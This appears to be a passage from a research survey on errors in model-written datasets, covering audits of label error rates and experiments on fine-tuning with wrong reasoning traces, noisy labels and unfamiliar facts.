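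Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search did most of this audit. In one pass, five copies examined each existing label and how GPT-4 had arrived at it. In another, five copies recomputed the score without seeing the old label. In both passes, four of the five copies had to agree. Three physicians then checked 50 items, mostly without seeing either label. The original labels matched the physicians' answers on 20% of these items, and the recomputed labels matched on 74%.

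Neither percentage applies to the whole dataset, because the researchers chose the 50 items from those where the original and recomputed labels disagreed most. But the choice of labels affects scores beyond those 50 items. Current models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original labels than against the recomputed ones.

*DisastQA* (2026) gives approximate error rates for model-written drafts of questions and answers about disaster-management documents. Human annotators found factual inaccuracies in 15–20% of the drafts and ambiguous wording in 10–15%. About a quarter of the multiple-choice drafts had wrong options that were too easy to rule out, and 20–25% of the open-ended answers left out relevant facts. These categories may overlap, so the rates can't be added to get a total error rate.

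Models do much better at extracting what a text states explicitly. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, had Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B read prompts and list the instructions in each. After rule-based filtering, people checked 180 listed items from 50 prompts and found 176 correct, 3 partly correct and 1 incorrect, so 2.2% had some fault. As many as four of the 50 prompts (8%) could have contained a faulty item. The researchers acknowledge that a list may omit an instruction that another annotator would include, which an audit of the listed items would not reveal.

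The error rate was higher on a harder task, despite a stronger model and more filtering. For *RankJudge* (2026), Tang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations about documents, with a deliberate flaw in one turn of one conversation. Each pair's label records which conversation is worse, where the flaw is and what kind it is. GPT-5.5 then checked its own work in three stages and rejected 379 of 1,200 pairs. The researchers read 120 of the remaining pairs that separated good judge models from bad ones, and found 17 noisy or ambiguous (14%, 95% interval 9% to 21%).

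For law, the closest evidence is a test of models rather than an audit of a dataset. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models, without documents, on 59 questions whose answers changed when an official correction replaced the first published text. Of the 127 answers that matched either version, 57 (45%) matched the erroneous one. Another 167 answers matched neither, and only one reply was a form of "I don't know". The researchers chose questions where the first published text had been wrong, so 45% is not an error rate for legal questions in general. But a teacher model writing legal answers without documents could repeat the same superseded text.

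### The audits side by side

| Dataset | What a model wrote | Filtering before the audit | Who checked, and how much | What counted as an error | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Instruct | Instructions, inputs and outputs (GPT-3) | Repetition and format | One author of Wang and colleagues, 200 examples | Any faulty part | 46% |
| Unnatural Instructions | Instructions, inputs and outputs (text-davinci-002) | Repetition and format | Honovich and colleagues, 200 examples | Any faulty part | 43.5%; wrong outputs 21.5% |
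| SPARQ | Problems and solutions (Gemma 2 27B) | None | Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 1,000 pairs | Its answer differs from the label | Rises as the solve rate falls |
| open-rs | Mixed sources | Varies by source | Ielanskyi and colleagues, sample size not given | Wrong label | About 15% |
| OpenMathReasoning | Solutions (several models) | Varies by source | Li and colleagues, 38,272 problems | Any reason for removal | 11.7%; wrong or missing answers 0.4% |
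| MedCalc-Bench | Choice of score (GPT-3.5) and extracted values (GPT-4) | Not stated | Gemini 2.5 Pro for Ye and colleagues, 1,047 labels | Label wrong or impossible to compute | At least 27% |
| DisastQA | Draft questions and answers | None | Human annotators, sample size not given | Factual inaccuracy | 15–20% |
| PRISM | Lists of instructions (Qwen3.5-9B) | Rules for format and duplicates | Human reviewers, 180 items from 50 prompts | Item not fully correct | 2.2% |
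| RankJudge | Pairs of conversations (GPT-5.5) | Three checks by GPT-5.5 | Tang and colleagues, 120 pairs | Label wrong or ambiguous | 14% |

An average of the last column would have no clear meaning, because it would combine different kinds of error (wrong answers and badly worded questions), different units (single list items and whole conversations), and data at different stages (raw drafts and data left after a third of the examples had been removed).

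The error rate measured in a single dataset can vary severalfold depending on what counts as an error. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) reports an automated audit of maths questions and answers taken from textbooks. More than 90% of the records passed a check that the answer fitted the question, but fewer than half passed a check that the record matched its source passage. On the second check, 28.6% failed and the rest were uncertain. An answer can be right without support from the passage, so a developer who wants correct maths would judge this data differently from one who wants traceable sources.

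Audits that also judge teaching quality find even higher rates. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) found that about two thirds of the model-written multiple-choice questions for data science courses fell short of the instructors' aims. Some contained mistakes or invented concepts. Others had correct answers but were poor for teaching because they tested trivial knowledge or gave the answer away, as in a question about a "unified analytics engine" that names the section "What is Spark?".

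Error rates can also vary widely within a dataset. Li and colleagues looked for doubtful labels in AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions they cannot answer. They counted the items on which four of their own trained models all contradicted the label. These made up 33% of a subset of medical questions and 7% of a subset of questions whose answers depend on time or place. The four models had all received the same special training, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The researchers treat a high percentage as a reason to review the labels manually, not as proof that they are wrong.

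### What raises or lowers the rate

A stronger teacher model probably makes fewer mistakes on the same task, but none of these audits varies only the teacher. The nearest comparison is in MedCalc-Bench, where Gemini's labels matched the physicians' far more often than the older labels did. Gemini also had web search, a tool for running code, five attempts per item and the option of giving no answer, so the gain does not come from the model alone.

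Stronger models also have less of an advantage when the mistake is in their training data. In the test on officially corrected texts, the share of erroneous answers did not visibly depend on model size. All five models gave the erroneous version on three of the questions.

**Difficulty.** Nearly every audit that separates examples by difficulty found more errors in the harder ones. In *ChartRevise* (2026), a dataset of instructions for editing charts through code, 34.6% of 4,611 multi-part edits were marked as done although at least one requirement was unmet. The developers eventually removed 1,240 records, 997 of them from the hardest of three tiers. This is partly because edits with more requirements have more chances to fail. If a model misses each requirement 10% of the time, an edit with three requirements goes wrong 27% of the time.

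When difficulty is measured by how often models reach the label, part of the relationship between difficulty and wrong labels is circular. If an easy problem has a wrong label and a student model solves it correctly in 15 of 16 attempts, all 15 count as failures and the problem looks extremely hard. This effect would produce the pattern that Ielanskyi and colleagues saw in open-rs, and it contributes to the results for SPARQ and RankJudge. In SPARQ, the checking model may also have made more mistakes on the harder problems.

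Whether difficulty causes wrong labels or wrong labels make questions look difficult, selecting hard examples also selects wrong labels. An audit of the full dataset would understate the error rate in a subset chosen for difficulty. Havrilla and colleagues discarded problems with solve rates below 10%, which removes many wrong labels, and above 90%, which removes the pairs most likely to be valid. Training on harder problems still helped their student model. Tang and colleagues dropped the hardest 5% of their pairs after a human check found that the doubtful labels were concentrated there. Systems such as R-Zero, which target questions at the edge of a model's ability, also risk collecting invalid ones.

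Giving the teacher a source text helps most when the text states the answer. The PRISM lists are one example. Another is *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), which gave GPT-4o mini the reference answers and had it judge whether maths solutions were correct. People agreed with its judgements on 91% to 95% of the solutions, depending on the dataset. That is good, but 5% to 9% disagreement is high for a task that is mostly comparing two answers.

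Supplying a source text helps less when the model has to interpret it, combine facts or write something new. MedCalc-Bench and DisastQA both supplied source texts and still had many errors. RankJudge rejected any pair with an unsupported claim outside the deliberate flaw. This check rejected 29% of the biomedical pairs that reached it, 21% of the financial ones and 11% of the machine learning ones.

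Working out what a person is referring to seems to be harder still. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used models to link messages in long conversations to earlier remarks and to a profile of the speaker. A later check kept only 422 of 806 proposed links to distant remarks and 752 of 1,544 proposed matches with the profile. Some rejected proposals may have been right, so the rejection rates are not error rates, but the proposals clearly needed checking even though the whole conversation was available.

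Source text can also introduce errors. When the instructors in the data science study gave their model the course materials, it produced a multiple-choice question with no correct option. A teacher model that follows an uncorrected error in a legal text will write a wrong answer that passes any check against that text.

### Labels written by people

Human-written labels are not reliably more accurate. Tang and colleagues cite earlier audits that found errors in about 6% of questions in heavily used parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test, and about 3% of labels in popular image test sets. Error rates can be much higher for difficult material.

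FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from professional mathematicians. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, used AI to help review 350 of the problems, then revised 135 and removed 12. The error rate was therefore 42%, close to the 2022 rate for GPT-3's instructions, though the FrontierMath problems are much harder.

Careful human review also misses errors. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems into a language a computer can check, and reviewed the translations. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then searched for mistakes, and the researchers confirmed errors in 11 of the 50. In another 7 cases, the models found that the theorem's original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

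Errors in human-written labels are also more common on questions that models appear to get wrong. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), one of the researchers looked up the reference answers to 100 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and found 3 wrong. All 3 were among 25 questions that the researchers had deliberately included in one half of the sample because a model had supposedly answered them incorrectly.

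Comparing synthetic and human-written data is therefore fair only if their questions are similarly difficult and the auditors define errors the same way for both. Otherwise, easy human-written questions will look better than hard synthetic ones for reasons that have little to do with who wrote them. Even specialists' answers may need correcting after a model disagrees. Mathematicians submitted the questions for the Leipzig benchmark, and the organisers had them correct four more answers after an initial review, while testing models. Three of the four corrected answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's.

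## Fine-tuning on reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

Student models trained on a teacher model's wrong solutions can become almost as good at maths as those trained on its right ones. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found this mostly with long solutions that contained a few mistakes, and with students that could already do much of the maths. Fine-tuning on solutions with mistakes throughout clearly harms a student and can leave it worse than before.

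### How a wrong step enters the loss

The loss in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adds a penalty of −log p for each token, where p is the student's probability for that token, whether or not the answer is right. In a hypothetical reasoning trace of 600 tokens, a multiplication error by the teacher might make 12 tokens wrong (the digits of the product, of the sum that uses it and of the final answer). The other 588 tokens, or 98%, are still worth copying because they show how to set up the problem, choose the operations, order the steps and present an answer in the expected format.

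The share of tokens that are wrong understates their share of the loss, because the loss is larger for tokens to which the student gave a low probability. If the correct tokens have an average loss of 0.2, and the student gave each wrong token a probability of 5%, for a loss of 3.0, then the 2% of tokens that are wrong produce 23% of the total loss. An error that the student would often make itself has a higher probability and adds less to the loss.

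The updates to the student's parameters are weighted in a similar way. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, compare the standard loss with a simpler one, −p, that some researchers prefer. The two are related by:

∇(−log p) = (1/p) ∇(−p)

Here ∇ stands for the direction and size of the update. Under the standard loss, a token with a probability of 5% produces an update 20 times as large as it would under −p, while a token with a probability of 90% produces one only 1.1 times as large. If low-probability wrong tokens caused much of the harm, switching to −p should reduce it.

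### Right and wrong traces from the same teacher

Yu and colleagues drew 3,000 problems from DAPO-Math-17K, a set of maths problems with known answers, and had Alibaba's Qwen3-4B attempt each one 16 times. A program compared the final answers with the known ones and sorted the 48,000 attempts into 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong. They trained four student models on each set separately, for three passes through the data, and tested them on five collections of maths problems, with 16 attempts at each problem.

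The students trained on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right traces, and 94.7% of their improvement over the original models. Across the four students and both losses, training on wrong traces gave scores 0.9 points lower on average, ranging from 2.5 points lower to 0.4 points higher. The average gap was 1.0 points with the standard loss and 0.8 with −p, so the choice of loss had little effect on the gap. But when students trained on much longer traces, averaging about 9,000 tokens, −p lowered the scores of all four models in that test by 5 to 29 points compared with the standard loss.

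The pattern held in most of the variations that Yu and colleagues tried. On tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science and programming, the average gap was around one point, sometimes in favour of the wrong traces. With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the teacher, two students scored 0.6 and 0.1 points lower on maths when trained on wrong traces than on correct ones. With long traces from Qwen3-4B's "thinking" mode, the gaps were 0.5 and 2.1 points.

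One pair of traces from the paper shows why a wrong trace can be useful. The problem asks for the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 2008/4, or 502. The wrong trace simplifies the fractions correctly and explains the cancellation, but starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and arrives at 503/2. A student model can still learn from it to look for cancelling terms, which is the main idea of the solution.

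Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly teaches a student model how to work through a problem, and depends much less on the facts in the traces. They tested this by giving students the training questions again. Qwen3-4B-Base answered 13.1% of them correctly before training, 36.4% after training on traces with right answers, and 34.6% after training on traces with wrong answers. If it had just memorised the wrong answers, its score would have fallen.

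That test is easier to pass than it may seem, because there was often no single wrong answer to memorise. A question could have up to 16 wrong traces, perhaps with several different final answers. A dataset that gives one wrong answer to each question, or repeats the same mistake across many questions, could do more damage.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues mixed right and wrong traces. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.4% after training on 512 right traces, and 26.4% with 2,560 wrong ones added. The benefit shrank as the number of right traces grew. Both runs made 15 passes through their data, so the model trained on the larger set also took about six times as many steps. Adding wrong traces was better than adding none when right ones were scarce, but this comparison doesn't show how well 2,560 more right traces would have worked.

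### A closer match, and a harder task

In the main comparison by Yu and colleagues, questions that the teacher usually solved contributed mostly right traces, and those it usually failed contributed mostly wrong ones. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) matched the questions more closely by choosing at most one right and one wrong trace for each. The teacher, Gemma 2 27B, attempted the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. This gave 5,809 right traces and 6,076 wrong ones, so at least 4,385 problems appeared in both sets.

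The gap was larger here for one student, Gemma 2 2B. Over five runs, it averaged 22.3% after training on right traces and 18.3% after training on wrong ones, a difference well outside the variation between runs. Other students showed smaller gaps. Gemma 2 9B scored 34% with right traces and 32% with wrong ones, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 22% and 23%. These are the best scores each student reached on the test set during training, so they are all somewhat too high.

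The gain from wrong traces also looks smaller when compared with the gain from adding worked examples to the prompt. Before training, Gemma 2 2B scored 12% on MATH, or 17% with four worked examples in its prompt. After training on 6,076 wrong traces, it scored only about one point higher than that 17%.

Chandra and colleagues also emphasise that training on wrong model-written traces beat training on correct human-written solutions. Gemma 2 2B averaged only 16.2% after training on the human solutions. But this result is better evidence about writing style than about errors. The student's loss at the start of training was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong traces, so the model-written text was closer to what the student would have written. When the teacher reworded the human solutions while keeping their logic, the student's best score rose from 17% to 20%.

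*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025) also found that student models learned less from human-written explanations than from model-written ones. The teacher models were given the known answers and had up to three tries to produce a matching response, so wrong answers can't explain the difference. To measure how much errors harm a student model, researchers need right and wrong traces from the same teacher.

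Training on wrong traces instead of right ones reduced accuracy much more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. One right trace ends in (86 − 50) + 63 − 42, which is 57, while a wrong one ends in 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which is 31. Three student models were trained on about 7,100 traces of each kind in separate runs, and those trained on wrong traces were roughly half as accurate as those trained on right ones.

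| Student and test | Before training | After right traces | After wrong traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, five maths tests (Yu and colleagues) | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, same tests | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, same tests | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, same tests | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH (Chandra and colleagues) | 12% | 22.3% | 18.3% |
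| Gemma 2 2B, Countdown | 0% | 36% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 0% | 38% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 0% | 34% | 18% |

The first four rows use the standard loss. Before training, the Countdown students scored zero without examples in the prompt and 6% to 16% with four examples. They had more to learn from the traces than the maths students did, which may be why correctness mattered more for them. A wrong Countdown trace is also a failed search, so it never shows how to reach the target.

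### How wrong a wrong trace is

The correctness of a final answer is a poor guide to the quality of the steps before it. Chandra and colleagues read 40 reasoning traces from two teacher models. Six of the 20 traces with right answers had faulty reasoning, while 13 of the 20 with wrong answers had only minor problems.

In one of their problems, a student must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one of the two maths courses. The correct answer is 9 ways. One trace counts the same case three times and gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Another splits the problem into the correct three cases, but twice says there are 6 ways to choose two courses from three, instead of 3, and gets 15. A filter that compares final answers would keep the first trace and discard the second, although the second uses the better method.

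Two sets of reasoning traces can differ only modestly in the quality of their steps even when one set's final answers are all right and the other's are all wrong. If the traces with right answers contain some bad reasoning and those with wrong answers contain mostly good reasoning, similar results from training on each set don't show that bad reasoning is harmless.

To test that directly, Chandra and colleagues prompted the teacher model for solutions in which every step used invented formulas. One problem was to find how many lemons make 4 gallons of lemonade if 24 lemons make 32 gallons. The answer is 3, but the flawed solution multiplies by the square root of the number of lemons, later divides by a cube root, and gets 9.26. The researchers mixed flawed solutions with correct ones in different proportions and trained Gemma 2 2B on each mixture.

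| Share of fully flawed traces | Best accuracy on MATH |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

A dataset in which a quarter of the traces were fully flawed did about as much harm as one made up entirely of ordinary wrong traces. When all the traces were fully flawed, the student scored below the 12% it had scored before training. The loss at the start of training was nearly the same for fully flawed traces (0.59) as for right ones (0.57), so it didn't predict the harm.

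Few teacher models would write solutions this bad unless told to. But 7 of the 20 ordinary wrong traces that Chandra and colleagues read were also wrong throughout, so a developer can't assume that every wrong trace contains only a small error.

### Errors that spread through later steps

The effect of an error also depends on its position and on how later steps use it. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer, which distinguished local mistakes, such as a single miscalculation, from logical errors that corrupt every later step. Models tolerated many local mistakes in their training data but were very sensitive to even small amounts of logical errors.

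In the bakery problem, 17 bags of 12 rolls and 5 left over make 209 rolls. If a trace states that 12 × 17 = 194 but then adds 5 to the correct product, 204, the error is local and the answer is still 209. If the next line adds 5 to 194 instead, the error spreads and the result is 199. If the trace starts by dividing 17 by 12, every later line continues the wrong calculation, even if the arithmetic is correct.

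Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, studied errors that carry through the rest of a solution. They took correct solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and used a program to insert six kinds of mistake, based on ones a model had made: wrong arithmetic, a made-up number, a wrong operation, a value in the wrong place, an extra step or a missing step. The program changed either the first or the last equation and recalculated everything that followed. They also varied the share of corrupted examples from 10% to 100%, and whether the error was in the working, the final answer or both. Including one clean version, they made 361 training sets for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model.

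Accuracy after fine-tuning fell steadily as the share of corrupted examples rose, from 43.61% with clean data to 13.80% when every example was corrupted. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last, as expected if part of the harm comes from errors spreading to later steps.

Training on correct working with a wrong final answer did the most harm, and training on wrong working with the right answer did the least. This may be because the grader checked only the answer line. A student model that learned to solve a problem correctly and then write an unrelated number would get no credit for its working. The scoring may therefore explain the apparent conflict with the idea that good steps matter more than the answer.

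These losses are far larger than those Yu and colleagues found with naturally wrong traces. No experiment isolates the reason, but length is one plausible cause. The traces from Qwen3-4B averaged 1,337 tokens, so 12 wrong tokens would be less than 1% of a typical trace, while GSM8K solutions are often a few lines long. In one two-equation example from Misra and colleagues, an error in the first equation changes both results and the final answer.

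Errors may also do more harm when they are consistent, as with confusable-pair noise. The program that inserted wrong operations always swapped addition with subtraction and multiplication with division, while inserting a random number did less harm than the other kinds of error. A teacher model that keeps making the same error could therefore be worse than one that makes many unrelated errors.

### Other differences between the training sets

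Question difficulty can hide the harm done by errors. If the teacher solves one problem in 15 of 16 attempts and another in 2 of 16, the first contributes 15 right traces and 1 wrong one, and the second contributes 2 right and 14 wrong. The wrong traces therefore come disproportionately from hard problems. If models learn more from hard problems, this could offset some of the harm from the errors.

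In SPARQ, Havrilla and colleagues raised Gemma 2 9B from 38% to 47% on MATH by fine-tuning it on its own attempts at model-written problems, keeping only attempts that matched the intended answer. In a separate test with 32,768 examples per training set, a model trained on problems with an average solve rate of about 20% scored more than 2.5 points higher than one trained on problems with an average of about 80%, even though the harder problems were more often invalid.

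Havrilla and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning tolerates a lot of noise. But difficulty and noise rose together, so the 2.5 points are the benefit of harder problems minus the harm from their errors, which could be substantial. Training on equally hard problems with the invalid ones removed would measure that harm. The 2.5 points are also well above the 0.9-point gap between right and wrong traces in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, so harder questions could in principle have hidden much of the harm there.

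Yu and colleagues have some evidence against this. They trained two larger student models only on problems that each model already solved in at least 7 of 8 attempts, 444 problems for one and 643 for the other. Both improved about as much as they did with 3,000 random problems. Training on 500 problems with many traces each also worked about as well as training on 16,000 problems with a few each. The choice of questions seems to matter little in this set-up, which makes a large hidden disadvantage less likely. Errors in the answer key could still make the comparison less reliable, because a sound trace would count as wrong if it disagreed with an incorrect key.

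The wrong set was also 16% larger than the right one, but that probably explains little of the difference in scores. When Yu and colleagues sampled 64,000 attempts instead of 48,000 and kept the right ones, the four student models' average score rose by only about 0.4 points.

The difference in dataset size is a bigger problem in an experiment from *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching models to reason more briefly. A student model trained on all 1,000 traces scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, both US maths competitions. A student trained only on the 421 traces with correct answers scored 43.3% and 33.3%. Fan and colleagues conclude that wrong traces contain useful reasoning, particularly because filtering removed many of the long attempts at hard problems.

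Each test has only 30 problems, so the differences come to 2 problems on one and 6 on the other. The scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a single attempt per problem. The student trained on the full set also had more than twice as many examples. No run used 421 traces chosen at random from the 1,000, so the benefit of including wrong traces can't be separated from the benefit of more data. The paper's formula for building the examples also puts the correct answer after the reasoning, so some of the "wrong" traces may have been paired with a correct answer.

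The student's prior knowledge is probably the most important condition. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues with the standard loss, average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 16% to 34% after training on right traces and to 33% after training on wrong ones. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose less, from 55% to 64% and 63% respectively. Much of the gain therefore came from students becoming more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. A trace with a mistake can still help with this by showing how to lay out the work and when to stop. The Countdown results suggest that such a trace is less suited to teaching a method the student has never used.

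### When reinforcement learning follows

Fine-tuning often only prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which can remove much of the damage. Misra and colleagues trained each of the 361 fine-tuned students further with reinforcement learning on all of GSM8K's training problems, using the correct answers. Accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption. The worst version had solved almost no problems after fine-tuning, scoring 43.57 points below the clean one, but after reinforcement learning no version was more than 1.83 points below it.

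Accuracy after fine-tuning therefore did not predict accuracy after reinforcement learning. The correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.00, depending on how many attempts the students had. A correlation near zero is unsurprising when the final scores barely differ, and the narrow range of those scores is the more informative result.

Some fine-tuning was still necessary for good results, since reinforcement learning alone reached only 35.00%. Fine-tuning first on just eight short examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, raised the final score to 69.30%, compared with 60.71% after fine-tuning on correct GSM8K solutions. The false sums showed the student where to put its reasoning and its answer, though they could not have taught it arithmetic. Misra and colleagues suggest that long training on full solutions may also have narrowed the range of approaches the student tried later.

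For a developer who plans to stop after fine-tuning, the relevant result is the fall from 43.61% to 13.80%. The recovery depended on correct answers in the second stage and on training until performance levelled off. It was observed in one small model on one set of school problems. Misra and colleagues expect larger models to recover more easily, but they did not test any.

### Invented facts

None of these experiments shows that a student can safely train on invented facts. A model that trains on a wrong multiplication result has usually seen many correct ones, and other traces in the same dataset will contain more. But the model may have seen nothing that contradicts an invented court ruling or drug dose. Correct tokens around the invented claim don't protect the student either, because they teach it to present the claim fluently, and a short label may have no correct tokens around it.

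The tests would also miss this kind of harm, because they measure whether students can solve new problems, and a false claim from one training example would rarely affect the score. Yu and colleagues also trained two students on science questions, and wrong traces again worked about as well as right ones. On tests outside maths, the students trained on wrong traces scored 0.6 and 0.9 points higher than those trained on right ones. But the researchers measured overall accuracy and did not test the students on particular false statements in their training data.

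## Fine-tuning on wrong labels, facts and advice

The harm done by wrong labels, facts or advice depends heavily on whether the errors in a dataset are consistent with one another. In the most direct test, random errors in a tenth of the labels did almost no harm, while consistent errors did about twice as much harm as random ones at the same rate. Training on new facts can make a model lose facts it had already learned, even when the new ones are true. Training on deliberately bad advice can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, but accidental mistakes may not.

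### Wrong labels

In November 2026 Khan and Misri measured how much accuracy a student model loses when it is trained on wrong labels. Their training data was 2,818 customer messages written by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B that remained after the blind second pass. The student, Laya, is a small model that reads a message and picks an option from a list, such as the department that should handle it. Training on the full dataset raised Laya's accuracy on 1,065 test items from 69.4% to 86.9%.

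They then replaced some of the labels with wrong ones and trained Laya again. Random errors (symmetric noise) in 10% of the labels lowered Laya's score by 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4. The score fell by 3.4 points with 20% random errors and by 8.7 with 40%. Confusable-pair noise did much more damage, lowering the score by 7.4 points at 20%, nearly as much as random errors did at twice the rate.

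Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and runs differ by chance because training shuffles the examples. Four runs on the full clean dataset differed by 0.1 points, but two runs on a fifth of it differed by 2.3 points. The losses at 20% and 40% are therefore probably real, but their exact size is uncertain. The 7.4-point figure may also be slightly too high, because Khan and Misri chose the confusable partners based on how models trained on clean data handled the test items.

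Wrong labels also harm generative models. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained three models on three tasks and corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the target answers. They swapped "positive" and "negative" for restaurant and shop reviews, replaced answers to questions about a passage with answers from elsewhere in the dataset, and replaced French translations with unrelated French sentences. Typing and grammar mistakes in the input, at the same rates, seldom lowered a score by more than a point.

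The first four rows of the table come from Khan and Misri, who also trained a simple classifier based on word and character patterns. The last four come from Li and Sen.

| Student and task | What the wrong label says | Clean | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laya, sorting messages | A random other option | 86.9 | 83.5 | 78.1 |
| Laya, sorting messages | The most confusable option | 86.9 | 79.4 | Not run |
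| Simple classifier, sorting messages | A random other option | 85.9 | 79.1 | 66.4 |
| Simple classifier, sorting messages | The most confusable option | 85.9 | 75.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, reviews | The opposite | 94.4 | 90.7 | 57.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, reviews | The opposite | 94.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, questions about a passage | A random answer | 85.7 | 79.0 | 73.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, translation | An unrelated sentence | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.4 |

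The scores are accuracy, except in the last two rows, which measure overlap with a reference answer. Some of Li and Sen's results are erratic, so the general trend is more reliable than any single figure. Llama 2 scored 52.2 on the passage questions when 30% of the training answers were wrong, far below its score when 40% were wrong, and it scored best on reviews when 30% of the training labels were wrong.

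### Why errors that agree do more harm

Suppose a dataset has 12 topics, and 20 of its 100 messages about logging in have the wrong label. If the errors are random, each of the 11 other topics gets about two of these messages, while the correct topic keeps 80. The student is then trained on a clear pattern with scattered exceptions. If all 20 are labeled "password" instead, the student can learn that a certain kind of login message belongs under that topic.

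The gap grows with the noise rate. At 40% noise, random errors leave the correct label on 60 messages and each wrong label on only three or four, so the correct label is still far ahead. Confusable-pair errors leave it ahead by only 60 to 40. The simple classifier lost 19.5 points with random errors and 35.1 with confusable-pair errors.

Li and Sen's results fit the same explanation. Reviews have only two possible labels, so there is only one way to mislabel each review, and Qwen2-0.5B's performance fell nearly to chance when 40% of the labels were wrong. In the translation task, the wrong answers were unrelated French sentences with little in common, and the scores of the two larger models barely changed. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

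Khan and Misri's result may have a second cause, because the option that the errors agree on is also the hardest to tell from the right one. Login and password messages look alike, so the student depends on the labels to learn to tell the two topics apart. Khan and Misri did not test sending every error to one option picked at random, which would have separated the two causes.

Errors also do more harm when data is scarce. Random errors in 20% of rows lowered Laya's score by 5.6 points with half the dataset, compared with 3.4 points with the full dataset. Khan and Misri estimate that training on the full dataset with 20% random errors was about as effective as training on 1,100 clean rows, and that with 20% confusable-pair errors the equivalent was about 455. Deleting the 548 wrong rows would have been far better than keeping them, since Laya scored 87.0% with only 2,108 clean rows, but deletion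 requires knowing which rows are wrong.

Wrong labels can also make a model underconfident. Laya's stated confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy after clean training, but 24.3 points below it after training with 40% random errors. A system that sends low-confidence cases to a person would then refer far more cases than necessary. Part of this shift may come from the final step of training, which adjusted Laya's confidence using some of the corrupted rows.

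If the original training labels are wrong as often as the outside labeller disagreed with the test labels (3.5%), Khan and Misri estimate that random errors would lower the score by 0.1 points and confusable-pair errors by 1.3 points. Either loss would be small, but the same teacher, Qwen, labelled both the training and test data. If Qwen consistently mislabels one kind of message, a student that copies the mistake scores higher on this test.

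### New facts, even true ones

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Researchers had long suspected that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts encourages hallucinations, because it trains the model to state things it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked the model each question repeatedly, with different worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly.

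They then fine-tuned the model on known and unknown facts in various proportions and tested it on other questions. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly. If training stopped when performance peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of them and they did almost no harm. If training continued for 50 passes, the model learned them all and its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple formula describes the pattern well:

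accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all training facts)

For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

In the most extreme case, the training data contained only unknown facts. When training stopped early, the model correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions about the facts it had recalled most reliably beforehand, but after 50 passes through the data it answered only 55.8% correctly.

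All of these facts were true, so checking them against a reference work would not have removed any. Even a dataset with no wrong labels can therefore make a model less accurate if it contains enough facts that are new to the model and training lasts long enough for the model to learn them. Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts because they feared that these might have different effects.

### How one fact damages another

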